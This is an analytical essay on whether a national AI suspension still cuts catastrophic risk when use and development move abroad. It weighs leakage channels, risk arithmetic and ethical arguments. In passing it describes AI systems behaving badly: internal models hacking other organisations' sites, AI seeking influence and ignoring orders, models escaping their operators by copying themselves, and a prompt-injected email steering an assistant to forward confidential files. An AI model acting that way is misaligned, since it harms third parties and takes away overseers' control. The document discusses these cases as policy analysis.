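# Does a national AI suspension still reduce risk if use and development move abroad?

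## What a national AI suspension is and how activity moves abroad

A national AI suspension is a binding government order that stops a class of AI systems in one country, across all the companies that provide them there. Supporters hope it would lower the risk of a catastrophe. The usual objection is that users and developers elsewhere would carry on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this objection on 8 September 2026, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, argues that the US could usefully slow its own companies for a while even if China refused to, because those companies have a substantial lead and Chinese developers take much of their progress from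 American work.

Other senior Republicans share Bessent's view. A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", which he said would have serious consequences for national security (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He had already warned on CNN that "China will overlap" the US (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown on similar grounds (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Johnson did favour independent auditors, though, and thought companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to.

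Many people who want a slowdown also don't ask one country to go first. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that the idea works only if countries do it together. The AI Futures Project would also prefer joint action, but it disagrees with Bessent about what the US should do if there is no agreement.

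The risk here is that AI systems come to pursue goals their operators did not intend. This could happen suddenly, if a system escapes its developer's control, or gradually, as governments and businesses become too dependent on AI to switch it off. In a mild example of the sudden kind, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress.

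### Stopping use and stopping development

A use suspension stops people from running AI systems or offering them to users. The closest American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

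The bill would apply to one system at a time, so it is narrower than a national suspension. If Homeland Security switched off one company's model, most of its customers would presumably move to another American company. An order against the whole class of systems would remove that option, leaving foreign services and models that people can run themselves.

The Center for American Progress reports that the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 and removed them from sale for weeks, while exempting Chinese models with published parameters from the review framework that American developers face. Such controls leave foreign alternatives unrestricted. A national suspension, as defined here, would have to cover both American and foreign models.

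A development suspension stops the training or improvement of more capable systems, but existing ones may keep running. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules for reviewing models. It would also ban superintelligence outright, which it defines to include any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would restrict some future use as well, because new advanced systems would need federal approval before release. It is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

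The AI Futures Project describes a simpler version, which it thinks the US government could impose with almost no preparation. Companies could use their computing power only to run models for outside customers, and would have to leave the rest idle. Training of new frontier models would stop, but the chatbots and coding tools already on sale would keep working and earning money. The Project admits that companies might stockpile training data to use when the order ends, and that their engineers would go on finding cheaper ways to run their existing models.

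A use suspension pushes activity abroad much faster than a development suspension, because it displaces every user on the day it takes effect. A development suspension like the Project's displaces hardly anyone at first, since the products stay on sale. Customers have a reason to switch to foreign models only once those are clearly better than the domestic ones, which have stopped improving.

### Four channels of leakage

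Leakage is the rise in AI use or development abroad that the suspension causes. The term comes from climate policy, where carbon leakage means the extra emissions abroad caused when one country restricts its own.

The fastest way to move AI use abroad is to switch to a foreign provider. An individual can open an account with a foreign chatbot in minutes, and a small software company can change the address its programs send requests to in perhaps a few hours. Banks and hospitals would need longer because they must sign contracts and complete security reviews before sending data to a new supplier. A government can tell internet providers to block foreign services and payment companies to refuse them. That would stop many casual users but would be less effective against people who know how to route their traffic through another country.

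Users can also run a model at home. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and no one can recall it. This option has recently become more attractive. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes a JPMorgan analysis that found that two Chinese open-weight models released in the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the best American ones while being free to download and much cheaper to run. A user who already has suitable machines could be working again within a day or so. But the largest models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so most people would need someone else to host a copy.

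This counts as leakage, even though the user and the computer both stay in the country, because the activity has moved out of the order's reach. It has shifted from a few large companies that a regulator can inspect to any number of private machines.

Relocation is much slower. Developers can set up abroad, researchers can take jobs there, and companies can move their computing. A development suspension gives them the stronger motive to move, because it forbids their work. Individual researchers might leave within months if another country gives them visas. Renting foreign computing power could also take months, if any is available, but a new data centre with its own power supply takes years. The home government can obstruct all of this. Sanders and Casar would set prison terms of up to 20 years for people who try to get around the pause, and they list export controls among the means of preventing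 superintelligence in other countries. A suspension of a few months would probably end before much relocation happened. One that lasted for years, or that companies expected to last for years, could lead to much more.

The remaining channel is money. Foreign developers gain the customers that domestic companies lose, and investors follow them. Revenue can start to shift in the first week of a use suspension, but it affects what foreign developers can build only after they have bought chips, hired people and trained a new model. The size of the effect depends on what was holding those developers back. New customers help developers that were short of money, but the extra revenue may do little for those short of advanced chips until they can buy more. A halt in use can therefore speed up development abroad, even though the order doesn't cover training.

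### Foreign progress that would have happened anyway

AI activity abroad would grow even without a suspension, and that growth is not leakage. Suppose foreign services handle 100 million requests a day when a country suspends AI use, and would have reached 130 million a year later without the suspension. If they instead reach 150 million, foreign use has risen by 50 million requests a day, but the suspension caused only 20 million of that increase.

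Objections to a pause often fail to distinguish work that moves abroad from work already under way there. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* replied to the open letter of March 2023 that asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It objected that a US moratorium would have no force in other countries, whose governments and companies "would continue to invest in building large AI systems". This objection concerns existing work abroad, and it would hold even if no customers, researchers or money left the US. Bessent similarly said that China would not stop, but he did not say that it would do more because the US had stopped.

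Johnson's worry about losing an edge is a different one, because a country that stops advancing loses its lead even when leakage is zero. He presents this as a national security problem, and it may be a serious one, but whether it makes a catastrophe more likely needs a separate argument.

Leakage reduces what a suspension achieves, because the suspension causes the new activity abroad, whereas independent foreign progress leaves an existing danger in place. "The Chinese won't pause" is therefore a good reason to think that an American halt would not be enough, but a weaker reason to think it would achieve nothing. The case for the second conclusion is stronger if the main danger comes from the first system anywhere to pass some level of ability, and if a Chinese developer would reach that level soon after an American one. The halt would then do little more than delay the danger, and its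 value would depend on how long the delay lasted and what people did with it.

Foreign progress also depends on American progress more than the objection assumes. One reason is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's ability without the developer repeating the research behind it. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent himself told Congress in September that Chinese firms distil from closed American models, meaning those whose parameters the developer keeps private. The AI Futures Project argues from this that if American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal. They would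 still advance, but more slowly than if American companies had continued.

A suspension can therefore slow foreign development as well as speed it up. A development suspension leaves current models on sale, so foreign rivals can keep distilling them, but it gives those rivals nothing newer to copy. A use suspension that shuts the models down also ends the copying, but it sends the models' customers to those same rivals. Bessent's remedy, more American open-source models, would make a later use suspension harder to carry out, because any model with published parameters would stay in circulation after the order.

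His objection is also conditional. The Center for American Progress points out that he based it on China's refusal to cooperate, so he might in principle change his answer if China became willing. By November, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was preparing for a US–China dialogue on advanced AI, and the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, though such a channel is far short of a joint halt.

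### Countries that host developers and countries that import AI

Bessent, Johnson and the AI Futures Project all have in mind a country that hosts leading developers. Most countries host none and import AI instead, meaning their people use systems that foreign companies build and mostly run on foreign servers.

A country that imports its AI has almost no frontier development to suspend, so in practice it can only suspend use. It would have to block foreign services and ban local businesses from buying them. Few developers or researchers would leave, because few work there. Foreign companies as a group would lose customers, although one might gain some if the block missed its service. Users who lost access would look for a way around the block or run an open-weight model. Unless the country is a very large market, the pace of AI development elsewhere would hardly change, and the suspension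 would mainly affect how much people at home depend on these systems.

A host country has more power than an importer, but also more ways to lose activity to other countries. It can stop the training of the most capable models, which no importer can do, and it can cut off the outputs that foreign rivals distil. Its companies also serve foreign customers from servers on its territory. If a US use suspension switched off those servers, a Brazilian business that relied on an American model would lose access at the same time as American businesses, and no US order would prevent it from switching to a Chinese provider. The US government could avoid this by exempting foreign customers, but the systems it considers dangerous would then keep running in American data centres.

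## How to tell whether leakage defeats the purpose

When a Brazilian business switches to a Chinese provider after an American halt, that is leakage, but it doesn't show that the halt failed. Someone who thinks leakage defeats the purpose has to argue roughly as follows:

1. When a country halts AI, the activity moves abroad.
2. The activity that moves is as dangerous as the activity that stopped.
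3. The danger abroad reaches the country that halted.
4. So the halt does not lower that country's risk.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. The activity might stop, as when people who planned their holidays with a chatbot go back to a search engine. It might continue in a safer form. For example, a company that let an AI agent run its network for days at a time might now find only a weaker model that needs an engineer to approve each step. Or the danger might stay abroad. If foreign hospitals can no longer work without AI, that is mostly a problem for their own countries, but a system that escapes its developer's control could do damage anywhere.

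The conclusion also needs a stronger first premise than most people would defend. If 60% of the use moves abroad and stays just as dangerous, the other 40% has still stopped, so partial leakage alone doesn't show that the halt failed. The halt can still fail if the use that moves becomes much more dangerous abroad, so any assessment has to consider together how much use moves and how dangerous it becomes.

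A halt can also fail without any leakage if people at home ignore it. Brookings thought that a ban on training would depend on companies reporting on themselves, and that the government would rarely catch a violation unless a whistleblower came forward. Secret training at home makes the halt less effective, but it isn't leakage, and the leakage rate counts only the use that the order actually stopped.

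### Futility and perversity

"Defeats the purpose" can mean that the halt changes nothing or that it makes the danger worse. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman called the first claim the futility thesis and the second the perversity thesis. He first set out the idea in a 1988 lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, where he pointed out that it is hard to argue both at once. A reform that has no effect can't also backfire, so the two arguments usually come from different critics.

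In debates about AI, futility and perversity claims are easy to confuse. Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), a post on an online forum, listed several arguments by the researcher Carl Shulman against an immediate pause in development. One was that a pause that isn't nearly universal would be only a minor delay, which is close to a futility claim. Shulman replied in the comments that the post had left out his most important argument, which is a perversity claim. He thinks an American slowdown without an agreement would narrow the lead over China, leave less time for safety work when it matters most, and so make a catastrophe more likely. Showing that the delay would be longer than Sharpe suggests could answer the first argument but not the second.

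Hirschman also described a third argument, the jeopardy thesis, in which critics grant that a reform might work but say it would endanger something valuable that people already have. Much of the opposition to a halt takes this form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". House Speaker Mike Johnson has a similar worry about losing an edge. Brookings added that a moratorium would delay advances in medicine and education and that the courts might strike it down. These may be good reasons to oppose a halt, but a halt could lower the risk of catastrophe even if they are all correct.

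Hirschman doubted that reforms backfire as often as their critics claim. He argued that some benefit usually survives the side effects. Seatbelts may make some drivers careless and so cause a few extra accidents, but he thought it very unlikely that they raise total deaths. According to most local accounts, a 1936 land reform in Colombia had only led landowners to evict their tenants, but Hirschman looked into it and found that it had done a good deal of what it was meant to do. In a later essay for The American Prospect, he described a memo with a long list of ways absent fathers might dodge a new child support scheme. He noted that we learn very little about how common such reactions will be by imagining them. Likewise, we learn very little about how much AI activity would move abroad by listing the ways it could.

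I would not lean on his optimism too heavily here, though.

Hirschman's reason was that governments make most policies in small, repeated steps, which lets them notice and correct bad effects. A national suspension would be a large step that no government has taken before, and a government might not get a second try.

### Danger that grows with use

Some dangers grow with the amount of AI use. If each hour of AI work carries a small chance of a serious accident, twice as many hours carry about twice the risk. For these dangers, suspending use lowers total risk if it removes more risk at home than leakage adds abroad.

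Suppose the suspension stops an amount of domestic use U, and each unit of that use carried a risk h. The halt then removes a risk of U × h. If the leakage rate is L, foreign-provided use rises by L × U. If the relative hazard is R, each of those new units carries a risk of R × h, and so leakage adds L × U × R × h. Dividing the risk added by the risk removed leaves L × R. The halt lowers risk if

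leakage rate × relative hazard < 1.

The share of the original risk that returns is the leakage rate multiplied by the substitute's relative hazard. With 60% leakage and equal hazard, 60% of the risk returns, so the total falls by 40%. If the substitute is twice as hazardous, 120% returns and the total rises by 20%. The break-even leakage rate is 1 divided by the relative hazard, which is 50% for a substitute twice as hazardous. If the substitute is half as hazardous, even complete leakage would cut the risk in half.

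Climate economists use almost the same calculation. In *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets*, Fowlie and Reguant (2020) show that in a simple model of trade, leakage depends only on how much foreign production rises because of the policy and how much carbon foreign producers emit per unit. They criticise regulators for judging the risk of leakage by the emissions of domestic factories, when foreign factories' emissions matter more. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, since it would know far more about the system it was switching off than about whatever people used next.

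Estimates of carbon leakage vary widely. Fowlie and Reguant's median estimate for American manufacturing under a hypothetical carbon tax is 46%. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, found a median of about 3% and an average of 14% across countries and industries. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites one study with a range of 25% to 130%. Above 100%, a region's climate policy would raise global emissions. These rates already include the difference in emissions per unit, so they are comparable to the product for AI, not to the leakage rate alone. They show that leakage can occur without cancelling a policy's benefit, but they are a poor guide to its size for AI, because a chatbot user can change provider in minutes while a steel company needs years to build a mill abroad.

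A halt will nearly always have some effect on this kind of danger, because the product would equal exactly 1 only by coincidence. The futility claim is more realistic if it says the gain would be too small to be worthwhile. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* gives the example of a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tons while another country's rise by 95. Total emissions fall by 5 tons, but few politicians would want to pay for that. A use suspension that closed every AI service in a country but lowered the risk by only 5% would have the same problem.

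In the example, the halt removes 40% of the risk that the halted use was causing, but the world's total risk falls by a smaller percentage. If other countries were already using as much AI as the halting country, with the same hazard per unit, total use would fall from 200 units to 160, a drop of 20%. The more AI other countries would use without the halt, the smaller the percentage reduction in total risk, but that use never turns a reduction into an increase.

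People often discount the danger they could remove because other danger would remain. The philosopher Jonathan Glover describes this mistake in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). Someone who could save one person from a famine may give up because the famine will continue, although that person's life matters just as much as it would if nobody else were starving. Glover also considers harms too small to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers still go hungry. Under what Glover calls the principle of divisibility, each bandit did a hundredth of the harm. A small country that accounts for 1% of the world's risky AI use could likewise count its share as 1% rather than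 zero.

The simple product works when harm builds up gradually. Glover contrasts this kind of harm with voting, where one more vote changes nothing unless it decides the election. If the danger is passing a point of dependence beyond which governments can no longer switch AI off, a halt that leaves use far above that point may achieve little, while a smaller cut elsewhere could be enough to keep use below it. The simple product would be misleading in both cases.

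A low leakage rate would also mislead if the people who kept using AI were the most dangerous users. Suppose 10% of a country's use carries all of the risk, and only that 10% moves abroad. The leakage rate is low, but the risk hasn't fallen. The test still gives the right answer if the relative hazard compares the use that moved with the country's average use before the suspension. In this example the relative hazard is 10, and multiplying it by the 10% leakage rate gives 1, meaning no reduction in risk. A regulator who compared only the two models, and ignored who was using them and for what, would wrongly expect the risk to fall by 90%.

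Whether a suspension reduces risk can depend on whose risk is counted, so anyone who claims that it does should specify whose. A government may care more about its own residents than about everyone else, and could count only the share of the new danger that reaches them. At 60% leakage with a substitute twice as hazardous, the world's risk from this activity rises by 20%. But if the halted use had endangered only residents, and half of the new danger falls on foreigners, the residents' risk falls by 40% while foreigners face a danger they didn't face before.

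### Danger from any single system

One AI system would be enough to cause some catastrophes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the view that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere on Earth, would threaten everyone. Counting users doesn't help much in measuring this danger, because a foreign developer could gain millions of customers without getting closer to building such a system, or could gain one researcher who solves the problem that was holding it back. It is more useful to compare the chance of a catastrophe with and without the halt.

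Suppose that over some period a domestic system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a foreign system has the same chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. A halt that removes all the domestic risk lowers the total to 10%. Leakage may then raise the foreign risk, but the halt still reduces the total as long as the foreign risk stays below 19%, almost double its original level.

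A halt can tolerate more leakage when more of the risk is domestic. If the domestic risk is 10% and the foreign risk is 50%, the total is 55%. The halt then lowers the total by only 5 percentage points, so a fairly small rise abroad would cancel the gain. If the domestic risk is 30% and the foreign risk is 5%, the total is 33.5%, and a halt would cut it to 5% before leakage. This is partly why a halt in a country with leading developers could matter much more than a halt in a country that imports its AI.

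*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), which models AI development in two rival countries, uses monthly hazards. A monthly hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens that month if it hasn't happened already. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. Independent hazards can be added. In the example above, each country's 10% chance corresponds to a total hazard of about 0.105, and the two add up to 0.21, which gives the same 19%. The halt helps if leakage adds less than 0.105 abroad. This test still compares the danger removed with the danger added, but it no longer includes the amount of use.

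Gan's model also shows why the domestic figure isn't enough. When a foreign rival is racing, two of the rules he tests for slowing domestic development lower the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance of one. This result is about slowing development, so it doesn't directly apply to a halt in use.

The 19% figure assumes that the two systems fail independently. Suppose instead that developers in both countries use the same training method, which has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would make any sufficiently capable system turn against its operators. If that flaw is the only danger, the two systems would fail together, and the total risk is 10% whether one country builds such a system or both do. A domestic halt would therefore not reduce the risk, and any leakage that raises the risk abroad would increase the total. In this case the futility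 claim is correct without requiring a coincidence in the numbers.

The risks from different AI systems may be partly shared and partly independent. If a shared flaw carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and separate faults raise each system's chance to 10%, two systems together carry a chance of about 14.7%, and halting one would cut it to 10%. The risks seem unlikely to be fully independent when Chinese companies distil American models, because they may copy faults along with abilities. But faults could also come from how each company trains or monitors its own system, and those would differ more.

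The examples also assume that the halt removes all domestic risk for the whole period. A development suspension might come close to this if the main danger is from future systems, but only while it lasts. A use suspension could close every public AI service and still let companies test more capable models internally. The models that hacked other organisations' sites in July were internal. If internal testing left a 4% domestic chance, the total would be 13.6% rather than 10%, even without leakage.

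### Refusing to take part

Some people would want their country to stop even if other countries carried on. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote under Sharpe's post that everyone has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, "separate from whether everyone else does it". She also personally thinks that a unilateral pause would make the world safer because competitors would have less American work to copy, which is much the same reason the AI Futures Project gives. The duty, as she describes it, would hold even if that claim about risk turned out to be false.

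Glover discusses a scientist offered a job researching chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover judges actions by their consequences and accepts that an action isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for ethics students. But he thinks people reach that conclusion too quickly. The scientist could do something more useful with his time, and his refusal might make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he took the job and secretly worked as slowly as possible, he would have to lie constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

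Glover admits that side effects like these don't always decide the question. A scientist whom nobody listens to, and who has a large family and no other job prospects, might do more good by accepting the job. Many people would still want him to refuse. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person should take no part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world.

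Glover objects that other people may suffer so that we can avoid doing wrong ourselves. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the other nineteen. Williams didn't think it obvious that the traveller should agree. Glover thinks refusing would be wrong, though he could admire the horror of killing behind the refusal. He thinks the Solzhenitsyn principle appeals to us partly because we confuse judging an act with judging the character of the person who did it.

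If leakage were 60% and the substitute twice as hazardous, the halt would raise the risk by 20%, even though the government could truthfully say it had stopped contributing to the danger. Other people would have to live with the added risk. Whether the halt makes anyone safer depends on what happens abroad, while the duty to stop is the same however much activity moves there.

Someone could still believe that a country should not take part in something so dangerous, even if staying out makes people somewhat less safe. That position is coherent, but its supporters should admit the added danger rather than present the halt as a way of reducing risk. It is also harder to defend for a government than for a scientist who refuses to take part, because the scientist mostly gives up his own salary, while the government would be accepting extra danger on behalf of its residents, many of whom may disagree.

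A refusal can reduce risk if it changes what others do. Glover describes what he calls spirals, in which a small party wins a few more votes, looks more likely to succeed, and so attracts more voters at the next election. A country that halted first might start a similar spiral among governments. The gain in safety would then come from the other governments' reactions, not from the duty to refuse. Glover warns that we often can't tell in advance how many votes it takes to start a spiral, or how fast it will grow.

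## Which dangers stay where AI is used and which cross borders

A country that halts AI can remove some dangers completely, even if no other government follows. Suppose a Danish agency lets an AI system decide who receives housing benefit, and the system starts rejecting valid claims. The system can do this harm only because the agency acts on its decisions. If Denmark stops letting it decide claims, it can no longer deny anyone benefit there, even if the same model keeps making bad decisions in Brazil.

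A danger is *tied* to domestic use if the harm can happen only while an AI system has access, authority or trust inside the country's own institutions. A system has access if it can operate something, such as a payment system or a valve. It has authority if its decisions take effect without anyone's approval, and trust if people act on its advice without checking it. The developer's nationality and the server's location don't matter. If a model hosted in Virginia decides Danish claims, the danger is tied to use in Denmark, and a suspension that covered only Danish companies would miss it.

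A national halt almost by definition helps with dangers tied to where AI is used, because it removes something the harm needs. It is less obvious how many of the serious dangers are tied in this way, or whether a country could keep AI out of its institutions while its competitors automate theirs.

### Power grids and benefits offices

The most local dangers come from AI systems that run public services. If an AI system balances supply and demand on a power grid, one bad decision could black out a city. Suspending AI use would return those decisions to human operators. This would remove the danger even if every chatbot user in the country switched to a foreign provider, because AI use abroad would not give a foreign model control of the grid.

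Some related danger would remain after a national suspension. The national grids of continental Europe are connected, so a failure in a neighbour's AI-run grid could still cut the power at home. Mistakes abroad pose much less risk to a benefits office, but a suspension would not undo the mistakes the office's own system had already made. Someone would have to find the claims it had wrongly rejected and pay them.

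The office would also need people who could do the work. If it had dismissed its caseworkers years earlier, payments might stop for months, which could hurt more claimants than the AI's errors did. A government that wants to be able to halt AI safely therefore has to keep trained staff and manual procedures while the AI still works well, which costs money and brings no visible benefit at the time.

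### When officials and firms can't act without AI

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slower kind of failure. He expects machine learning to be much better at goals that people can easily measure than at the things they care about. A police force that wants to prevent crime might instead use it to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. At first, officials would notice and correct such problems. But as the systems became more complicated, officials would need AI to make the corrections too, and human intentions would matter less and less.

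Christiano also worries that some AI systems would come to seek influence for themselves. They would be useful and harmless while people could still replace them. In one of his examples, military leaders find that their automated forces ignore an order, and their attempt to respond depends on the same machinery. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared the situation to delegating work to 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them from taking it back.

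According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), people could lose power even if AI systems never sought it. The paper argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Its citizens could still vote, but they would have much less leverage, and automated police would not refuse an unjust order.

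Most of this danger stays where AI is used, since it builds up inside a country's own institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control has to happen where society adopts AI. An early halt would let people keep their jobs, skills and bargaining power. Halting later would be far harder. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects the visible downsides of restraint to grow as AI enters the economy, the military and daily life. A halt would therefore be easiest early on, when the public would see the least reason for it.

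A domestic halt would do less to protect culture, which Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to change. They imagine AI systems producing most news and entertainment, and ideologies spreading without many human believers. Foreign films, news and propaganda would still arrive after a halt, and a government could keep them out only by censoring them.

### Competition from countries that automate

Christiano writes that some states may "put on the brakes" but will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about states that rely on people for defence, economic development and regulation. They warn that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their institutions, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least say. Limits on AI would then be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinated. They cite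 MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

On this view, the dependence comes back even if the halt works perfectly at first. A government might exempt the army because a rival has automated its own, then exporters because they are losing orders, and then the tax office because revenue has fallen. Or it might refuse every exemption and grow so weak that a stronger state could dictate its policies.

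How quickly this would happen depends on how much AI helps the countries that keep it. If a rival's economy gained 2% a year on the halted country's, its relative size would grow by about 22% in ten years. That would hurt, but countries live with bigger gaps. If it gained 10% a year, its relative size would grow to about 2.6 times what it had been, and few governments could ignore the military consequences. Many experts expect something closer to the second case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

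The pressure would also vary by sector. A benefits office doesn't compete with foreign benefits offices. Keeping 5,000 caseworkers costs money, but the government won't lose a war or an export market over it. Courts and grid control rooms are in much the same position. Exporters and armies, however, have to keep up with foreign rivals on prices and weapons. A country could probably keep AI out of its courts for decades, but a ban on all AI would weaken it a little more every year. Unfortunately, a loss of control would also be most dangerous in the army.

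Kulveit and colleagues would probably object that the separation wouldn't last, because they expect influence in one part of society to spread to the others. Companies that grew rich from AI in the permitted industries could lobby to allow it in courts and ministries too. This is a serious problem for a partial halt, but it is one of domestic politics, and a country could resist it with ordinary measures such as limits on lobbying.

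A short halt faces much less of this pressure. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Allan Dafoe, who argues that economic and military competition shapes large-scale outcomes even though everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while. A suspension of a year or two may be short enough to be one of those choices. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. If progress did slow, competitors would gain less from automating, and a suspension would be easier to maintain. The US could cause some of that slowdown by stopping its own developers, but Denmark could not.

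Competition is a strong argument against one country giving up all AI permanently, but a much weaker one against a halt that is temporary or limited to institutions with no foreign competitors.

### A flaw in one widely used model

A danger can be partly tied to the place where AI is used. A bank, a hospital and a tax office may buy different products from different companies without knowing that they all run on the same model. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities it acquired in training, and that no single application reveals them all. These systems could also inherit a hidden flaw. If an unusual event triggered it, all three organisations might fail at the same time, although each had planned only for a failure of its own.

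Christiano thinks the worst version would start with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, which would put other systems in situations their training hadn't covered, and those would fail too. He fears that society will eventually depend on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover.

A domestic halt would take the country's institutions out of this chain. It would also preserve a workforce that could run them without AI, which may matter even more, because those people could help neighbouring countries recover. But the country would still have money in foreign banks and orders with foreign suppliers. If it imported most of its medicines, it could run short even if nothing failed at home. The halt would protect a fairly self-sufficient country much better than one that depended on trade.

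### Attacks from abroad

A country that suspends AI can still be attacked by people using it abroad. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, include misuse among the main catastrophic risks, and they think biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. If a terrorist group abroad used AI to design a pathogen, a country without AI would be as exposed as its neighbours. Its suspension would still stop people at home from getting the same help. If the country had AI companies, the suspension could also cut off foreign attackers who relied on their models, at least until they found a replacement.

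A national halt's effect on cyberattacks is harder to predict. Rendall and colleagues note extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced AI systems. An attacker abroad might send a ministry an email with hidden instructions telling the AI assistant that reads its mail to forward confidential files. This works only if the assistant has access to the files, so the danger is tied to where AI is used, and a halt would remove it. But the halt would also take AI tools away from the people who defend the ministry's network, while attackers kept theirs. A government could exempt the defenders, but their AI systems would then need deep access to the networks they protect, which is the kind of access the halt was meant to end.

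### Systems that escape their operators

An AI system that escapes its operator's control can harm people who never chose to use it. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, the victim was another AI company, Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary by Downes (2026), reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

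A domestic halt would prevent AI systems from escaping domestic operators, as long as it also covered models that companies run internally. It would not prevent an escape from a foreign laboratory or protect the country's computers from the escaped system, which could break into a hospital's records whether or not the hospital used AI. A hospital without AI would be safer only because it had no AI systems for the intruder to take over or deceive.

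The suspension order would also have to come before an AI system escaped. Barnett explains that developers may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model, but a single cluster with only a few can run it. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a cheap portable drive. A system that could copy itself and find its own computing power could therefore run in many places. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he thinks even these measures might fail.

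### Superintelligence built anywhere

The strongest case against relying on a national halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI argues that nobody knows how to make an AI much smarter than people reliably act in their interests, and that such a system could permanently disempower humanity from anywhere on Earth. If only the cautious countries stop, it argues, the others will build one. MIRI estimates that a US pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the US and China alone might gain a couple of years before someone else did. It concludes that a halt has to cover every country and be enforced.

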